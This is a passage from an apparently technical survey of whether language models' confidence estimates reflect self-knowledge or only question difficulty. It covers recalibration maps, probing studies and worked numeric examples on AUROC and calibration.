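Ma and colleagues studied how many labels such a map needs, using token probabilities as the raw scores. They tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of word problems: GSM8K, GSMHard (GSM8K problems with larger numbers) and SVAMP (simpler problems with varied wording). Isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labeled examples, but the number depended on how hard the dataset was. An easy dataset probably needs more, because 50 answers at 95% accuracy contain only two or three mistakes, too few to show which scores mistakes tend to get.

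Maps fitted without labels from the new domain were unreliable, as they had been for Xi and colleagues, whose TriviaQA map left an ECE of 0.274 on other factual questions. Ma and colleagues found that transfer between datasets and between models was often asymmetric, so a map that transfers well from one dataset to another may fail in the opposite direction.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the raw score takes only two values:

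| Raw score | Easy set: share of answers | Easy set: accuracy | Hard set: share of answers | Hard set: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 70% | 60% | 30% |

The two maps agree on the higher score and differ by 0.4 on the lower one. When the easy set's map is applied to the hard set, its confidence is 0.4 too high on 60% of the answers, for an ECE of 0.24. The hard set's map is off by the same amount on only 10% of the easy set's answers, so the ECE is 0.04. A borrowed map should therefore be better calibrated when the new domain has few answers in the score range where the two domains disagree, but checking this requires labels from both.

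Fine-tuning builds such a map into the model's weights, where it is harder to replace. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* compares GPT-4.1-mini trained on raw agreement with the same model trained on the accuracy observed at each level of agreement. In-domain AUROC was the same, but ECE was 0.23 to 0.40 with raw agreement and 0.04 to 0.08 with observed accuracy. The graded answers therefore affected only the scale of the estimates, which is specific to the dataset. In MMLU-Pro, for instance, agreement of eight in ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. A model that has learned this conversion will also apply it to questions where the same agreement corresponds to a different accuracy. The user can still correct the model's stated estimate using graded answers from the new domain.

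Recalibration also assumes that the user knows which domain a question comes from. Suppose a score of 0.5 means a 90% chance of success on school mathematics and a 10% chance on obscure facts, and a system receives equal numbers of both with that score. A single map fitted to the mixture leaves the score at 0.5, which is calibrated overall but 0.4 too low for the math problems and 0.4 too high for the obscure facts. Separate maps fix this only if the system can tell the two kinds of question apart.

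## Whether the estimate reflects the model or the question

A predictor can be fairly accurate just by recognizing kinds of question. If most models fail at sums with large numbers, a predictor that responds to large numbers will forecast failures well, even if it has no information about the model doing the sum. Most of the results so far fit that explanation, but they also fit one in which the predictor detects something about this particular model, such as whether it remembers a fact. In a footnote to their claim that P(IK) is about the model, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their predictor might have learned how hard each question is in general.

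### What each explanation predicts

If the estimate reflects the question's difficulty, an outside observer, such as another language model or a text classifier that reads the question, could produce it equally well. If it reflects self-knowledge, the model's hidden states contain information about its own chance of success that an observer can't get from the text.

A text classifier trained on a model's right and wrong answers, like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' assessor, can learn that the model is weak on sport without using its hidden states. A predictor that fits one model better than another therefore doesn't establish self-knowledge, and the observer it is compared with has to be trained on the same labels.

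A design that separates the explanations uses two models with the same average accuracy that fail on different questions, with each model's hidden states used to predict both models' success. Suppose that each model is either always right or always wrong on any given question, and that 1,000 questions divide as follows:

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | right | right |
| 200 | right | wrong |
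| 200 | wrong | right |
| 200 | wrong | wrong |

Both models are right 60% of the time. A predictor based only on question difficulty gives 1 to the questions both models get right, 0 to those both get wrong, and 0.5 to the rest. Its AUROC for model A is 0.92, although it contains nothing specific to A. On the 400 questions where the models disagree, its AUROC is 0.5. Equal accuracy matters because if A were much stronger, it would get nearly all of the disagreements right, leaving few failures among them to predict.

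Using each model to predict both also removes the effect of one model simply being a better reader of questions. Write A→B for the AUROC of a predictor that starts from model A and predicts B's success. Then

own-model advantage = ½ · [(A→A − B→A) + (B→B − A→B)]

If A is the better reader and gains 0.05 whichever model it predicts, the first difference rises by 0.05 and the second falls by 0.05, so the advantage stays the same. If the estimates reflect only the difficulty of the questions, the advantage is zero.

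### Early signals that turned out to come from the problem

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUROC that most studies report into a within-question part and a between-question part:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. The usual design has one attempt per question, so λ is 0 and the pooled figure can't show whether a probe has learned anything about how a particular attempt is going.

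Bulut applied this to David's finding that a probe on the first four tokens of reasoning predicts success with an AUROC of 0.84. The test used a public set of 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, written by a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. A similar probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Bulut then scored the same probe separately within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts:

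| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The probe could not separate good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. The pooled figure also fell quickly, which Bulut interprets as a signal from the prompt that weakens as the model writes. David's AUROC rose over the first 32 tokens even within the easy and hard groups, but each group contained many different problems. The two studies also used different models, and Bulut ran the saved text through a compressed copy of the model, so the disagreement over the pooled trend is unresolved.

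After subtracting each problem's average hidden state, Bulut trained a new probe that reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at 32 tokens, so a little information about individual attempts remained. Probes trained separately on each problem showed a clear signal for only three of the 22. In two of those, the failed attempts were a quarter to a sixth as long as the successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning.

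*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mixture for a model that passes its input through the same layers several times. Across questions, question features predicted success about as well as hidden states did, but a signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question.

These results weaken the claim that early probes follow the model's reasoning, but they don't settle whether the information about the question is general or specific to the model. Bulut's "difficulty proxy" had an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, within the range that studies report for probes. The proxy is DeepSeek-R1's own pass rate on its other attempts at the problem, and 92% of problems had only one other attempt, so it is a rough estimate of the model's marginal accuracy. A model that predicted its own marginal accuracy exactly would do at least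 as well, and its AUROC would also be 0.5 among answers to the same problem.

A separate test in the same study comes closer to using an outside observer. Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and predicted whether two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, would solve MATH problems. The baseline used only the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, simple counts from the problem text, and which model was answering. It had an AUROC of 0.828 on held-out problems. Adding fifteen measures of the first 512 tokens, including token entropy and changes in the hidden state, raised it to 0.853. With only 33 test runs, the 95% interval for the change was −0.054 to +0.167, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The baseline ranked all 16 Gemma runs perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.69 on the 17 Ministral runs, so public information about a problem was far more useful for predicting Gemma's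 results than Ministral's.

#### Difficulty depends on the token budget

Part of the reason may be that some models need to reason for longer than others. Bulut reran the problems that the models didn't solve almost immediately, starting from scratch with larger and larger token limits. The share that Ministral solved rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192, while Gemma's stayed at 10% to 12%. Ministral had mostly been running out of tokens, but Gemma couldn't solve most of the problems within the limits tested. Bulut also sorted all 89 problems by how each model succeeded or failed, and the two models fell into the same category on only 42. A problem's difficulty therefore depends partly on the model and its token limit.

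The token budget can also make a trace look as if it contains a breakthrough. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem, and a researcher cuts its trace at various points and allows 1,000 more tokens from each. Success jumps once the trace passes 2,000 tokens, even if nothing special happened there. Bulut controlled for this by comparing each continuation with a fresh attempt given the same total number of tokens. The partial trace met the criteria for progress that a fresh attempt couldn't replace in only one of 178 combinations of model and problem. Continuing still beat restarting in all nine comparisons with exactly matched budgets, but a long enough restart usually reached the same success threshold. A probe that predicts success better late in a trace may partly be measuring how much work is left.

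### Reading the answer through another model

An outside observer can also read the finished response. Zollo and colleagues tested this with BASC, their method for predicting agreement from one response. In place of the answering model's hidden state, they passed the prompt and response through a separate model, Gemma 3 4B, and used its representation of the text. Both versions learned their scores from five responses to each training question:

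| Input to the predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model's own hidden state | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 4B's representation | 0.083 | 0.159 | 0.705 |

The two are practically identical, even though Gemma has no access to the answering model's internal states. Another model can apparently get from the text whatever BASC learns from those states.

The estimate could still reflect more than the difficulty of the question, because Gemma also sees the reasoning trace. The answering model may hesitate, contradict itself or try several methods there, which gives Gemma clues to the model's state. BASC's training set is also small, and a predictor trained on thousands of questions might find information in the model's own states that is missing from the text.

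*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) has a similar result with fine-tuned models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU questions, given the response. Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. The researchers conclude that the predictor's strength matters more than whether it gave the answer. But Qwen could be better at judging answers in general while each model still has a small advantage on its own. The own-model formula would separate these effects.

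### Models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate them in 2022. They took two models with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters, and roughly equal ability, but different pretraining data. One had seen four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other had seen one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained a P(IK) predictor for each and looked at the TriviaQA test questions that only one model got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B:

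| Average P(IK) | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's predictor | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's predictor | 0.409 | 0.477 |

If the predictors tracked only general difficulty, any difference between the two sets of questions would move both averages in the same direction. The averages moved in opposite directions, so each predictor captures something specific to its model. The effect is small, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, on questions where a perfect predictor would give 1 in one column and 0 in the other.

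Each predictor had trained on its own model's successes, though, so the difference could come from the labels. Kadavath and colleagues therefore crossed the two, fine-tuning each starting model on each set of labels. The AUROC values were:

| Predictor starts from | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

The own-model advantage is ½ · [(0.8633 − 0.8631) + (0.8717 − 0.8460)], or about 0.013. Nearly all of it comes from predicting B's success. For A's success, starting from the other model made almost no difference. The results were similar on only the questions where the models differed.

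The two models shared a dataset, so they probably knew many of the same things, which made a large advantage hard to find. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such overlap hides self-knowledge in general. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using representations of the question from either that model or other models. The model's own representations had no advantage on ordinary test sets. On questions where the models disagreed, its own representations were consistently better for factual knowledge but no better for mathematical reasoning.

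The difference between subjects makes sense. Whether a model remembers an obscure date depends on what its weights store, which can't be inferred from the question. The factual advantage appeared gradually from the early-to-middle layers onward, which Ashuach and colleagues consider consistent with memory retrieval. In mathematics, correctness depends more on the reasoning the model has yet to generate, so the hidden state at the end of the question may mostly reflect the problem's type and complexity, which another model can also represent.

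### Adding articles and hints

Another way to test P(IK) is to add relevant information to the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter predictor gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had trained the predictor only on questions without articles. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

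They ran a similar test on GSM8K word problems, which were also absent from training. Showing more of a correct worked solution generally raised P(IK). Hints that led to a wrong answer, taken from the model's own failed attempts, produced lower scores than good hints, though they partly misled the predictor. Hints from a different problem lowered the score. A predictor trained on four kinds of task responded more consistently than one trained on trivia alone.

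This result rules out a predictor that has learned only which topics are hard. It doesn't favor self-knowledge over question difficulty as the explanation, because attaching the answer makes a question easier for any model, and an outside reader could see that too. A more telling experiment would add an article about a fact that model A can already recall and model B can't. If P(IK) reflects self-knowledge, the article should raise B's P(IK) much more than A's.

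### Comparison with human difficulty ratings

Human ratings give a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any language model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used ratings of AMC competition problems, estimated from the results of large numbers of students. They trained one probe to predict the students' rating and another to predict the model's success rate, both from the hidden states at the end of the question. These are the Spearman correlations between prediction and target:

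| Model | Probe, human rating | Probe, model's success rate | Word-count classifier, model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The hidden states describe how hard a problem is for students much better than how likely the model is to solve it. Noisy labels explain only some of the gap, which is still more than 0.2 for the Qwen models even with 50 samples per problem.

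The evidence for the difficulty explanation is weaker than it looks, because the probe for the model's success predicted the failures of gpt-oss-20b's majority vote better than the human ratings did at all three effort settings. As effort increased, the correlation between the probe's estimates and the ratings also fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. A strong model solves many problems that students find hard, so student difficulty predicts its failures poorly.

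The probe therefore learned something about gpt-oss-20b that student ratings don't contain. The experiment leaves open whether that information was private to the model, because Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probe with a word-count classifier, which is a weak observer, and not with another language model trained on the same success rates.

### Signals after the answer

A model might assess an answer it has already given more accurately than it can predict beforehand whether it will be right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. The model then saw its answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the line break immediately after the first answer. That state can't depend on the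 instruction to check the answer, which comes later.

The AUROC values compare this probe with the best combination of observable signals, such as token probabilities and stated confidence:

| What the probe predicts | Observable signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model accepts its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer is right, after a wrong first answer | 0.475 | 0.614 |

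The top two rows are about the model's verdict, which is often mistaken, since the model accepted 68% of its wrong answers. Only the bottom row is about correctness. The effect in that row is modest, but the observable signals did no better than chance.

To check that the error-detection probe wasn't just measuring how well the model knew the topic, they added an estimate of P(IK) to the observable signals. The probe's contribution to predicting successful corrections did not shrink. But the P(IK) estimate also comes from a probe, so the error-detection probe's score could still reflect any part of marginal accuracy that the estimate misses. The share of correct answers among many samples would be a better control. They also report that the two probes' weights are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.007. This is weak evidence of independence, because two random directions in 5,376 dimensions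 typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude, and probes with very different weights can still make correlated predictions.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. They corrupted the answer tokens, which almost eliminated the model's ability to detect errors. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone recovered about 74% of the lost ability, so the model can use the information in this state when it judges its own answer. An outside observer's predictions, even if equally good, wouldn't show that. But the experiment doesn't show that the information is unavailable to an observer, since another model reading the question and the answer might also notice that they don't fit together.

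### Why calibration doesn't depend on the explanation

A predictor can be calibrated without any self-knowledge. In the invented example of models A and B, the difficulty predictor gives 0.5 to 400 questions, and each model gets half of them right. Its ECE is 0, the same as that of a predictor with perfect self-knowledge. Its Brier score is 0.10, compared with 0 for perfect self-knowledge and 0.24 for always stating the average accuracy. Someone using the difficulty predictor to decide whether to trust an answer gets a less precise estimate but isn't misled about the odds.

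A difficulty predictor can also help a router choose between a weak model and a strong one, since the router can send hard questions to the strong one. It does not help with choosing between two models of equal ability. In the example, a router that uses only difficulty has no basis for choosing between A and B on any question and stays at 60% accuracy, while one that uses each model's strengths reaches 80%.

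Claims about self-knowledge need stronger evidence than a low ECE or a high AUROC. When a model writes "60%" after supervised training, the number depends on its training labels, which researchers could have taken from another model. Kadavath and colleagues did this with P(IK), training predictors that started from models A and B on A's labels, and the one that started from B estimated A's chances as well as the one that started from A. Its estimates would be equally useful to someone relying on A, but they are not B's knowledge of itself.
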